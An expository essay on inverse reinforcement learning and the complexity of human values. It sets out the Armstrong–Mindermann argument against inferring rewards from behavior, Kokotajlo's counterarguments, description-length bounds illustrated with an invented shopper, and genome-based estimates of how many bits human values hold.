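Armstrong and Mindermann accept that what matters is the information a split adds to the policy. They think it adds a lot, mainly because judgments of rationality are contingent, meaning they could easily have been different.

In a 1984 study, the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors. The two groups' explanations differed systematically. Miller attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in cognition, experience or information.

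People within one culture disagree as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, which concerns two choices between gambles. In the usual version, the first choice is between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

The second choice is between

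- an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and
- a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, this combination is a mistake, because removing the same thing from both options should not change which is better. Someone could also defend it by saying, for instance, that they want never to have thrown away a sure million. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

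Armstrong and Mindermann also cite survey research from 1983 in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and a 2015 study of people's blind spots about their own biases. They conclude that a split would contain information about whoever made it, including their culture, personality and history, and how the issue was presented to them.

These findings are good evidence that behavior does not determine a single intended split, but weaker evidence that choosing one takes many bits. Suppose that all 8 billion people alive would split one person's policy differently. There are fewer than 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, programs shorter than 32 bits, and each outputs at most one split, so nearly half of the 8 billion splits would need at least 32 bits beyond the policy. The true number of bits could be far higher, but disagreement among people does not by itself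 establish more than that minimum.

A policy covers what a person would do in any situation, including what they would answer if someone asked which of their acts were mistakes, so it seems a short program could look up those answers and build a reward function from them. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the answers depend on the person's history and on how the question is asked, so somebody would have to choose the occasion and the wording. Specifying that choice takes bits too, though perhaps not many. The program would also need a rule for which answers to accept.

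### The failure to find a simple rule

The remaining argument for the conjecture is that people have long looked for a rule that infers wants from behavior, without success. Philosophers have proposed methods such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider all of these methods underdefined and disputed. The most explicit proposal is the economists' theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose rationally and infers their preferences from their choices. This is often an acceptable approximation, but taken literally it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail.

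Machine learning researchers have run into the same difficulty. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner and fitted a reward function alongside it, so that the two together would reproduce the behavior of simulated humans in small grid worlds. Without further assumptions, the method reproduced the behavior but learned reward functions that were close to arbitrary. An agent that optimized the learned reward earned about zero true reward on average, as expected for a random reward function in those experiments.

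Shah remarked that neural networks tend to favor simple functions, so the experiment was a rough test of fit and simplicity together. The test was very rough because training a network is not a search for the shortest program. The experiment shows that one practical method finds the wrong splits, which we would also expect if the right split were short but hard to find.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

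The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that these arguments lack the necessary comparison. Supporting Conjecture 9 requires showing that the intended split is longer than the shortest way to generate the policy, and showing only that the split is long is at best half of that. Human behavior comes from a huge, messy neural network in a very varied environment, so we should expect even its shortest description to be long.

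He proposed that the intended split is the shortest way to generate the policy, and called this the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. It is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove about degenerate splits. The split (p_π, 0), for example, contains a description of π. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest such description is "apply the intended planner to the intended reward function". The degenerate split therefore contains the intended one, plus code that presents the result as an indifferent planner with an empty reward function. So a search that tried the shortest splits first would reach the intended split before the degenerate one.

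Kokotajlo also rejected the inference from "contains more information than the policy" to "has a longer description than the policy". A program that computes the first million digits of the square root of two specifies a method as well as the digits, and nobody could tell from the digits alone which of several methods produced them. In that sense the program contains more information than its output, yet it is far shorter than a list of the digits. Similarly, there are always several ways to generate a policy, so specifying one adds information that the policy leaves open. But the shortest of them is, by definition, exactly as long as the policy's description length.

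Armstrong answered that the comparison was between different tasks. A program for a split outputs a planner and a reward function, while a program for a policy outputs only the policy. He argued that the simplest program for the policy does not build those two pieces and then combine them. If that is right, the hypothesis is false. But that claim is the point in dispute, and nobody can inspect the shortest program for a human policy to see how it works.

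Kokotajlo claimed only that Armstrong and Mindermann had given weak evidence against the hypothesis. He did not believe it himself. He thought better theories of the mind would probably describe behavior with many components, and people would then have to debate which of them an AI system should serve and which it should improve on. He also worried about strange short programs. For example, a simple simulated universe might produce beings who write down someone's policy in flaming letters, and "run this universe until the letters appear, then read them" might be a very short description of that person.

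### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo's other objection was that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the history of the universe, E, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also produce E. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws could be "then E happens", or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws could do nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest pair, since they can use it to generate E.

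The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to physics. Its laws are complicated, the laws and initial conditions contain information that the history does not, and physicists have been searching for the laws for centuries without finishing. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude from this that a preference for simplicity cannot lead to the true laws.

One reply is that physicists only need to predict. A degenerate pair predicts the history of the universe perfectly, and a degenerate split would work equally well for someone who only wanted to imitate a person. The split becomes a problem when the goal is to help the person do better than they do now. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that people attribute preferences to one another in this sense to satisfy them, not to improve their predictions.

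Kokotajlo responded that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose someone asks whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the laws are "then E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been perfectly safe. Physicists need the right division into laws and conditions to avoid such answers.

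But Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. A physicist who similarly knew what would happen under all possible conditions would have nothing left to find out about launch codes, whereas someone who knew everything a person would do in all possible situations would still not know which acts were mistakes. Armstrong made this point by imagining physicists with unlimited data and perfect reasoning, who could finish their task, while anyone looking for preferences would still have a decision to make. This difference seems to me the main weakness of the parallel.

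There is also more evidence about physical laws than about planners. A law of physics turns the state of the world at one moment into its state at the next, so any stretch of history contains countless examples of the same law. A planner turns a reward function into a whole policy, and an observer sees only one policy, produced from one reward function that nobody can see directly. The repeated examples are a reason to expect the true laws to be the shortest route to E. This reason has no exact counterpart for planners, though there may be a partial one, because a single want can explain many acts.

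Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who donates little to charity, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. This person may want to help the poor and be making several separate mistakes, or may want other people to think they care. Most of us would favor the second explanation because it is much simpler. The example suggests that simplicity helps people choose between two sensible splits, but it doesn't compare either with a degenerate one.

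Another participant in the exchange argued that if a very large number N of splits have about the same length as the intended one, the chance that the intended one is the shortest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that the lengths are similar but not equal. Adding a pointless twist to any good theory makes it slightly longer, and the existence of many such variants does not make the original less likely to be the shortest. This reply works only if most of the N splits are variants of the intended one. If they are variants of something else, the intended split is probably among the longer ones.

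### The bias function

Armstrong's most developed argument concerns the *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's error in each situation. Regret is one way to define it. Anyone who has the intended split can compute both the policy and the bias function, so the split cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong concluded that either a simple procedure produces the bias function from the policy, or the intended split is longer than the policy.

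He compared this with two files, each compressed as small as possible. One unzips to a picture and a small blank image, and the other to the same picture and a large, complicated second image. The second file must be bigger as long as its second image is at least partly independent of the picture. The picture stands for the policy, and the second image stands for the bias function.

The argument depends on the second image being partly independent of the picture. If the second image were the picture's photographic negative, it would be just as large and complicated, but the file would need only a short extra instruction to produce it. Kokotajlo made this objection in general terms. He argued that assuming the policy and the bias function together take more bits than the policy alone begs the question, because it assumes that his hypothesis is false.

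Armstrong conceded that a simple route from the policy to the bias function might exist. But he argued that anyone who believes in one has to support the claim, and that the failure to find one so far is evidence against it.

### The dispute as a single quantity

The chain rule for description length makes it possible to state exactly what the two sides disagree about. The following is a derivation from that standard theorem, and not a result that Armstrong or Kokotajlo put forward. Treat the policy, the planner and the reward function as finite tables, and let π* be the shortest program for π. The chain rule gives

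K(π, p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

Applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so describing all three takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the split:

K(π, p, R) = K(p, R) + O(1).

Putting the two together,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1).

The length of a split is the length of the policy plus the extra bits needed to specify the split given the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate splits add only a small constant number of bits. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the intended split also adds close to zero bits, because the shortest program for the policy already builds the intended planner and reward function. If Conjecture 9 is true, the intended split adds many bits.

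The equation also allows the added term to have an intermediate value, such as a few hundred bits. That would be negligible in a count of a million, but it would make the intended split far less probable than a degenerate one under a simplicity prior. The equation holds only up to a constant, so it cannot determine whether the intended split is 50 bits longer or 50 bits shorter than a degenerate one. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, read literally, concerns differences that small, though they don't matter for a rough count of bits.

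Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in a footnote. Let A be the shortest program that generates the policy, and let B be the shortest that generates both the policy and the bias function. If n programs no longer than B generate the policy, one can list them and specify B by its position, which takes about log₂(n) bits. So if B is only slightly longer than A, specifying B takes little information beyond the policy.

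This is because a policy cannot have too many short programs. When a computer runs random bits and B is d bits longer than A, every program on the list has at least 2^−d times the probability of A. All the programs for one policy together have at most a constant multiple of A's probability, so n is at most a constant times 2^d. With d = 40, specifying B's position takes about 40 bits plus a constant, which agrees with the chain rule.

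This also affects how much to infer from the long search for a rule. Suppose someone has the complete table of a person's behavior and knows the length of π*. They could find a shortest program by running all programs of that length in parallel until one printed the table. For a program of a million bits, writing down the length takes about 20 bits, plus a little to mark where the number ends. So if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, a short rule can get from behavior to wants by finding the shortest program and reading off its parts. Nobody could ever run it, because there are about 2^1,000,000 programs to try.

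Philosophers and economists were looking for rules that people could use. Their failure is reasonable evidence that no short, practical rule exists, but much weaker evidence that no short rule exists at all, because description length ignores running time. This also makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Neither side has measured the bits the split adds or given a method for estimating them.

### The intended split and its negation

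Proposition 8 holds however many bits the intended split adds to the policy. A split and its negation differ in length by at most c bits, so the negation of the intended split adds the same number of bits, to within c.

Kokotajlo thought this argument, too, would prove too much. One can invert any scientific theory in two places so that the changes cancel, and nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in science. Under his hypothesis, the intended split would still be the shortest, and its negation would be slightly longer because of the extra minus signs. Armstrong answered that the success of simplicity in other fields illustrates how inferring values from behavior is different.

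Physicists could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, adjust the equations to match, and make the same predictions, so it does not matter which convention a simplicity prior selects. The sign matters for wants because it determines whether a helper acting on the result gives people what they want or keeps it from them. If the intended split were three bits simpler than its negation, it would be only eight times as probable, and Proposition 8 does not guarantee even that difference. A count of the bits in a split could therefore be accurate to within a few hundred bits and still fit a reward function and its exact opposite equally well.

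## Working out the count under different splits

A split divides the information in a person's behavior between a reward function and a planner. The amount assigned to the reward function depends on the split chosen. An invented example, small enough to count by hand, shows how much that amount can vary.

### A shopper with 112 choices

A shop sells eight goods, and a shopper always chooses between two of them. Eight goods make 28 pairs. The shop can display either good first, with or without a sales banner over the shelf, so there are 28 × 2 × 2 = 112 situations.

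The shopper ranks the eight goods and normally takes the higher-ranked of any two. When the banner is up, though, for some pairs she takes whichever good comes first. If she ranks tea above coffee and this pair is affected, she always takes tea without the banner, but with it she takes coffee whenever coffee comes first. The affected pairs follow no pattern, so tea and coffee may be among them while tea and cocoa are not.

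Her policy is a list of 112 choices between two goods, which takes 112 bits to write out as a table. A shorter description gives her ranking and the affected pairs. There are 8! = 40,320 possible rankings, so naming one takes log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits. Recording whether each pair is affected takes another 28 bits. The total is 43.3 bits, plus a short rule for turning the ranking and the list of pairs into choices.

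In general, no code could be much shorter for shoppers of this kind. Two shoppers with different rankings make different choices when there is no banner, and two with different affected pairs make different choices when there is one. There are about 11 trillion possible shoppers, and it takes 43.3 bits to tell that many apart. A particular shopper may have a shorter description, for instance if she ranks the goods alphabetically, but fewer than one in a thousand can have one that is more than ten bits shorter.

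The short rule is a bigger problem for the example because in an ordinary programming language it might take a few hundred bits, more than everything else combined. The figures for the small shop leave it out. The rule matters less in a larger shop because its length stays the same while the other figures grow. With 1,000 goods, the ranking takes about 8,500 bits, the list of affected pairs takes 499,500, and the raw table takes about two million.

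### Four readings of the same behavior

Most people would call it a mistake to take coffee just because it comes first. Someone else might say that the shopper enjoys going along with the display during a sale. Both readings are splits, and there are two other, less natural splits.

| Reading | Reward function | Bits in the reward | Planner | Bits in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display effect as an error | Scores each good by her ranking | 15.3 | Takes the higher score, except that it takes the first good in affected pairs under the banner | 28 |
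| Everything wanted | 1 for whatever she takes in each situation, 0 for the other good | 43.3 | Takes the higher score | 0 |
| Nothing wanted | 0 for everything | 0 | Makes her choices whatever the scores | 43.3 |
| Ranking reversed | Scores each good by her ranking turned upside down | 15.3 | Takes the lower score, except that it takes the first good in affected pairs under the banner | 28 |

All four readings give the same 112 choices, and each takes 43.3 bits to describe. But what the shopper wants could account for 0, 15.3 or 43.3 of those bits, because the readings divide the total differently between the reward function and the planner. In the shop with 1,000 goods, her wants take about 8,500 bits to describe if the display effect is an error, and about 508,000 if everything she does reflects what she wants. Observing her further would not help anyone choose between these two figures.

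Reversing the ranking leaves the figure at 15.3 bits, but a friend who used the reversed ranking to shop for her would buy the wrong good every time.

The reward function can take other sizes too. Suppose four of the goods are food, and the shopper cares only about how these four compare with one another, while the rest of her ranking is habit. Ordering four goods takes log₂(4!) ≈ 4.6 bits, so the planner holds the other 38.7. Or suppose the pairs are listed alphabetically, and she really wants the first good in affected pairs from the top half of the list but chooses it by mistake in those from the bottom half. The reward function then needs 29.3 bits for the ranking and half of the yes-or-no answers, and the planner needs the other 14. Neither story is very plausible, but each fits her behavior perfectly and takes 43.3 bits in total.

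### Information that both parts contain

The two parts can hold some of the same information, so the total is not always the sum of their bits. Suppose the shopper wants whatever she takes when there is no banner, and her choices under the banner are pure reflex. The reward function then holds her ranking, which takes 15.3 bits. The planner has to hold all her choices under the banner, which reveal both the pairs the banner affects and how she ranks the goods in every other pair.

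To count the possible patterns of choices under the banner, we can draw an arrow from the better good to the worse one in each unaffected pair, and nothing between the goods in an affected pair. Since the arrows come from a ranking, they never form a cycle. There are 783,702,329,343 ways to draw arrows among eight labeled points without forming a cycle, so a code for these patterns takes 39.5 bits.

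Adding the two parts gives 15.3 + 39.5 = 54.8 bits, which is 11.5 more than her behavior takes. The excess is information about her ranking that appears in both parts. A program that outputs both needs to store it only once, so the joint description still takes 43.3 bits. Adding separate estimates of the sizes of a planner and a reward function can therefore overstate the size of the split.

The joint description gives the right total. The planner's contribution is the number of bits needed to describe it once the reward function is known. Here that is 28 bits, the same as when the display effect counted as an error.

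### How far the size of the reward function can move

The pattern in the shop example holds for any policy. The bounds below follow from standard inequalities about description length, applied to planners and reward functions. Only the lower bound on the whole split is part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

As before, no split can be much shorter than the behavior it explains, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. This is a case of a general result, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant: applying a function to an object adds at most the information needed to describe the function. In symbols,

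K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − O(1).

If a split is close to this minimum, then K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c for some small c. A description of both parts includes a description of the reward function, so K(R) can exceed K(π) by at most about c. By the chain rule, the planner then adds K(π) − K(R) bits, to within about c, given the shortest program for the reward function. If the behavior takes a million bits and the reward function takes 100,000, the planner adds about 900,000.

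These inequalities put K(R) between zero and roughly K(π), and the mixed split from Armstrong and Mindermann, which treats some situations as reflex and the rest as desire, shows that it can take every value in between. We put all the situations in a fixed order and choose a dividing point. In situations before that point, the person wants whatever they do. In the rest, the reward function is zero and the planner produces the behavior.

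K(R) is close to zero when the dividing point is at the start, because the person then wants nothing, and close to K(π) when it is at the end, because the person then wants everything they do. Moving the point forward by one situation adds one choice to the reward function, so K(R) changes only by the few bits needed to specify that choice, plus a constant. K(R) therefore passes close to every value between zero and K(π) as the point moves from start to end.

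A description of the split also has to specify where the dividing point is. With the shopper's 112 situations there are 113 possible places, so this takes about seven bits. For a person with a vast number of possible situations it could take many more, though only about the logarithm of the number of situations. A dividing point with a simple description takes fewer bits.

If someone's behavior took a million bits to describe, near-simplest splits would exist with 1,000, 500,000, and 990,000 bits in the reward function. Two people could report different figures from this range as the size of that person's values and still agree on every fact about the behavior.

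Without a limit on the length of the split, K(R) has no useful upper bound. The planner that always makes the shopper's choices works with any reward function. There are two goods to score in each of 112 situations, so a reward function made of random 64-bit scores takes 224 × 64 = 14,336 bits. More precise scores take more bits without changing her behavior.

That reward function is contrived, but a sensible one can also take more bits than the behavior. The ranking records which of two goods the shopper prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose she values each good to a degree that takes ten bits to record. The reward function then takes 80 bits instead of 15.3, nearly twice as many as all her behavior. How strongly she prefers one good to another never affects her choice between them. But it would matter to a friend deciding whether she would rather have her second favorite for certain or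 a coin toss between her favorite and her least favorite. The shopper never faces such gambles, so even her complete policy does not contain the answer.

### Four quantities that people call the bits in human values

"The number of bits in human values" can refer to at least four quantities:

- K(R), the bits needed to describe what a person wants, starting from nothing.
- K(p, R), the bits needed to describe what they want together with how they turn wants into actions.
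- K(R | π), the bits needed to describe what they want for someone who already has the complete policy.
- K(p, R | π), the bits needed to describe both for someone who already has the policy.

The shopper shows how far apart they can be. As before, the figures leave out short rules.

| Reading | K(R) | K(p, R) | K(R given π) | K(p, R given π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wanted | 0 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
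| Display effect as an error | 15.3 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking reversed | 15.3 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything wanted | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Display effect as an error, with strengths of preference | 80 | 108 | 65 | 65 |
| Random scores and a planner that ignores them | 14,336 | 14,379 | 14,336 | 14,336 |

All four quantities are about a particular split, so in principle all of them depend on it. But K(R) is the only one that varies much among near-simplest splits. For those, K(p, R) is close to K(π) by definition, and anyone who reports it has really measured the size of the person's behavior. The quantities that take the policy as given are close to zero. By the chain rule, K(p, R | π) is roughly the amount by which the split exceeds K(π), and K(R | π) can't be much larger than that. (The chain rule strictly requires the shortest program for π in place of π itself, which can make a difference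 of a logarithmic number of bits.)

Once a split is longer than the minimum, the other three quantities vary as well. Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagree about K(p, R | π). If Kokotajlo is right, the intended reward function adds almost no information beyond the behavior, but K(R) could still be anything from a few bits to the size of the behavior.

In the shopper example, the intended split appears to take few bits. Given all 112 choices, a short program can recover her ranking from only the choices she makes without the banner. The program is short because one visible feature, the banner, marks every situation in which she can go wrong. The program includes the judgment that choices under the banner are less trustworthy, but stating that judgment takes very few bits.

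Suppose there were no such marker. The shop might put the fresher good first in only some of the affected pairs, so that people who know the shopper would say she has a good reason to take it in those pairs and is careless in the others. If nothing in her choices shows which pairs are which, describing the intended split takes one more bit per affected pair than describing her behavior. With 14 affected pairs, K(R | π) rises from about zero to 14. Conjecture 9 is, in effect, that people are more like this second shopper.

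K(p, R | π) can also be far larger than K(R | π), because a planner specifies how the person would act even on wants she does not have. The display might affect the shopper in a different set of pairs if she had a different ranking. A full account of her planner would then need another 28 bits for each of the other 40,319 rankings, or about 1.1 million bits, and her behavior would reveal none of them. A friend who only wanted to shop for her would not need them. This is a reason to leave the planner out of a count of values, provided one has already used it to find the right reward function.

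K(R) is how much a programmer would have to write to specify someone's values from scratch, which is close to what Yudkowsky's thesis about the complexity of value concerns. K(R | π) is how much a learner would still lack after observing that person's complete policy. A real developer has only a partial record of what people do. If a short program could extract that record from the complete policy, the number of bits still missing lies between K(R | π) and K(R), up to a constant.

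The remaining choice can matter even when K(R | π) is small. Picking one of the four basic readings of the shopper takes only two bits, but that choice determines whether her friend brings home tea, coffee or nothing in particular.

### Dividing data into structure and noise

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem. They describe data in two parts, with a model that captures the regularities and a remainder that records everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi use a series of coin tosses as an example. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The structure is the number of heads, which takes about ten bits to state. The remainder is the order of the heads and tails, which is noise. There are roughly 2^876 sequences with 700 heads, so identifying the actual one takes about 876 bits. The total is about 886 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing down each toss.

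Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* comes closest to the split between planner and reward function. It writes data x as f(d), where the function f is the model and the input d is the remainder, and this has the same form as p(R) = π. There is also a degenerate solution, in which the model specifies the exact sequence. That model puts all 886 bits in the structure and leaves no noise, and its total is just as short. Statisticians break the tie by choosing the simplest model that reaches the minimum total. If the same rule worked for planners and reward functions, it would give a definite value for K(R).

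Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) explain in *Algorithmic statistics* why the rule makes sense for data. One can always move bits from the noise into the model. For example, one can cut the list of sequences with 700 heads into 1,024 equal pieces and add to the model which piece contains the actual sequence. This makes the model ten bits longer and the noise ten bits shorter. The simplest model has a special status because it can be turned into the others this way, while moving bits from the model back into the noise is not always possible.

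Planners and reward functions have no such asymmetry, because all the bits can move from either one to the other. Whether we treat the planner or the reward function as the model, the statisticians' tie-breaker selects a degenerate split, with the greedy planner in the first case and a reward of zero in the second.

According to Vitányi, the same thing would happen in statistics if the permitted models included a universal one, which can imitate every other model when given the right input. All the information could then move into the input, and every object would appear to have no structure. Vitányi avoids this by requiring the model to be a function that gives an output for every input. He shows that, with this restriction, functions, finite sets and probability distributions all give nearly the same amount of structure, with differences that grow only logarithmically.

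The greedy planner satisfies this requirement but still causes trouble. It gives an output for every reward function, and it can produce any policy if given the right one. The trouble arises because the two theories count the bits in the second part differently. In a two-part code, the remainder counts at its literal length. A model that specifies only "some sequence of 1,000 tosses" leaves a remainder of 1,000 bits, so its total is longer than that of the model that also specifies the 700 heads. In K(p, R), the reward function counts only at the length of its shortest description. Moving the shopper's 112 choices into the reward function therefore adds 43.3 bits rather than 112, so regularities that the greedy planner does not explain still shorten its total.

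Even in statistics, separating a model from noise may require extra restrictions. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that for any string found in the physical world, some very simple set reaches nearly the minimum total, so almost everything counts as noise. The argument assumes that strings with much information about which programs halt do not occur in nature. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on the permitted models and how they are encoded. Statisticians routinely impose such limits, for instance by considering only models in which each toss depends on the previous few.

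One could limit the shopper's reward functions too, allowing only those that score the goods themselves and ignore the display and the banner. This excludes the reading that she wants everything she does, but not the reversed ranking or an alphabetical ranking combined with a planner that ignores it. Both of these still take about 43.3 bits.

More fundamentally, wants and errors do not correspond to structure and noise. In a two-part code, one can check whether the remainder is patternless, as noise should be. The regular part of the shopper's behavior is the rule that she follows her ranking except in certain pairs under the banner. Given that rule, her ranking is one arbitrary item out of 40,320, and her affected pairs are one arbitrary set out of 2^28. A statistician who separated structure from noise would therefore count both her wants and her mistakes, all 43.3 bits, as noise.

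This does no harm when the aim is to reproduce the general character of some data. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a channel with limited capacity. The sender can say that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random, because any typical arrangement will serve as well as the original. Doing the same with the shopper would mean keeping the rule and drawing a new ranking at random, which would produce a typical shopper with the wrong preferences.

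Researchers have recently revived the distinction for observers with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines *epiplexity* as the amount of structural information that such an observer can extract from data. In the notation of *Compositional Objectives* (2026), one looks for the program P that minimizes

ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ p_P(D)]

among those that run within a time limit. Here ℓ(P) is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data D with its help. Epiplexity is the length of the best program.

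Unlike K(R), this number does not depend on a split, and researchers can estimate it. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that it measures structure whether or not that structure is relevant to any particular task. Suppose the shoppers in the store with 1,000 goods differ only in their rankings and affected pairs. The best program for that population would contain the rule they share, and each shopper's own 508,000 bits would go into the second term. The result would be the same whether or not anyone thought that taking the first good was a mistake.

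## Checking published estimates for the split they assume

Published figures relevant to the size of human values range from less than a kilobyte to about a terabyte, a factor of a billion. Much of that range exists because the figures measure different things, and several of them didn't require deciding which human acts are mistakes. Many estimates start from the human genome, since whatever people inherit has to fit into it.

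### The genome as an upper bound

Dearnaley begins *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* with an upper bound that assumes unlimited computing power. Someone with the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, plus some biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth, could simulate people atom by atom. Dearnaley puts the data at roughly 10 gigabytes. With more computing power, the simulation could cover whole societies, and researchers could study the simulated people to work out human values to any precision. Leaving aside what history and social context add, human values would then be no more complex than the genome. He thinks even this bound may be 10 to 100 times too high, partly because much of our DNA seems to do very little.

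The human genome makes up only part of the 10 gigabytes. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to specify because there are four possible bases. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) therefore gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, as the most the genome could conceivably hold. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik expect the real figure to be far lower because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

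Yudkowsky once tried to calculate how much lower. The argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) has four steps:

1. If half of each generation fails to reproduce, selection halves the possibilities, so it supplies about one bit per generation.
2. Copying errors change about one base in 100 million per generation.
3. Each harmful error eventually costs one death, however mild it is. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 just spreads to about 10,000 carriers first.
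4. Selection can therefore protect only about 100 million bases from decay. At two bits each, they hold 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and it didn't come out as expected. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the failure to the third step. Even if every mutation must be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to carry the most. Suppose the average genome carries N harmful mutations. Individuals typically differ from the average by about √N, and removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about that much. If N is 10,000, one round of selection removes about 100 mutations per genome.

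Under these assumptions, the amount of DNA that selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate. Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of 10^−8 allows 10^16 bases, over a million times as many as the human genome contains, so the limit no longer rules anything out. The assumptions are generous, since they include random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit. But Hledík and colleagues find that selection needs the least variation in fitness to maintain a given amount of information when it acts weakly on many sites. In one of their simulations, 1,000 sites held 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit each. Maintaining those bits took about a fiftieth of the variation in fitness that their formula for strong selection requires.

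Yudkowsky points out that the argument's failure does not show that the genome holds more than 25 megabytes. Comparing species gives a more direct estimate, because DNA that matters changes less over evolutionary time. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that a comparison of 240 mammals found such constraint on at least 11.6 percent of the human genome, or 332 million bases. At two bits each, these could hold 83 megabytes. An earlier estimate of 253 million bases would give 63 megabytes. Both figures assume that selection fixes each base completely. Weaker selection would mean fewer bits per base, while weak selection on the rest of the genome would add some bits.

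### Why a genome bounds wants and errors together

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that values, such as liking chocolate, and biases, such as anchoring on irrelevant numbers, come from the same fairly simple inherited machinery. DNA can connect a detector for cute faces to the cells at the back of the eye, because those cells are in predictable places. A detector for "I think this person has higher status than I do" is much harder to build in, because a learned thought has no fixed location in the brain for the genome to specify. On this account, DNA mostly specifies things like the learning architecture, from which both values and biases develop.

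Even the detector for cute faces doesn't clearly belong with either wants or errors. A circuit that makes such faces rewarding could contribute both to a parent's love for a baby and to a judge's leniency toward a baby-faced defendant. Most people would call the first a want and the second an error, but a description of the genome contains only one circuit for both.

The standard inequalities for description length show what a genome can bound:

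K(π) ≤ K(genome) + K(environment) + K(decoder) + O(1).

The environment is everything that shaped the person after conception, including chance events during development. The decoder is a program that grows a body and a brain from DNA. The left side is the person's policy, which a planner and a reward function produce together. To get from the policy to the reward function, we must add K(R | π), whose size for the intended split depends on whether Armstrong or Kokotajlo is right.

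Dearnaley's bound therefore covers human values only if the step from simulated people to their values takes few bits. He leaves that step to researchers, who would watch simulated shoppers offer more for chocolate after seeing a high number and would have to decide whether to count this as a mistake. The description must also include their rule for deciding. Someone could try to avoid writing the rule by simulating a research institute and adopting its conclusions, but the description would then have to specify which institute.

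The decoder raises a smaller problem. Commenters under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* note that a strand of DNA would be useless to aliens who had no instructions for reading it, and that lizard DNA in a human egg would probably not produce a lizard. One commenter would be surprised if writing an organism's description in the programming language C added more than 1 to 10 megabytes. If that guess is right, the decoder would add little to an estimate of 750 megabytes but could add up to 40 percent to an estimate of 25 megabytes.

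### What people learn after birth

The environment can contribute far more information than either the genome or the decoder. Another commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* distinguishes two ways a small genome could lead to a complicated brain. One is protein folding, which is hard to compute but adds no useful design information. The commenter compares it to the video game Minecraft, which generates a whole world from a short number called a seed. If a particular arrangement of blocks takes 100 bits to specify, finding it at a chosen spot means searching through about 2^100 seeds, however elaborate the generator is. The other way is learning, which can add useful information because it takes in new data. The code that trains a neural network is usually much smaller than the trained network, and a brain can likewise come to hold much more useful information than the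 DNA that built it.

A technical report on brain emulation, which a commenter on the same page cites, gives a rough ceiling for one adult. It estimates that storing a human brain in enough detail to run it would take 8,000 to 1,000,000 terabytes. Even the lower figure is about ten million times the size of the genome. Such a record would include much biological detail that doesn't affect behavior, so the policy could be far smaller. Like the genome, both would contain the person's wants and errors together.

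In a comment under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky explained that the 25-megabyte limit applied to the brain's core learning algorithms, and that the brain becomes more complex once its neurons are exposed to the world.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth relies on the same distinction in *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*. A listener summarized his argument as saying that the genome is so small that the inborn generators of human values can have at most tens or hundreds of parts, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector. When the listener asked whether this contradicts the thesis that human values are complex, Wentworth answered that it doesn't, because simple generators can take in a lot of data about the world and produce complicated values. If someone identified the generators and gave an AI system data like the data people grow up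 with, the system should be able to reconstruct human values about as closely as the values of people from similar surroundings ordinarily match.

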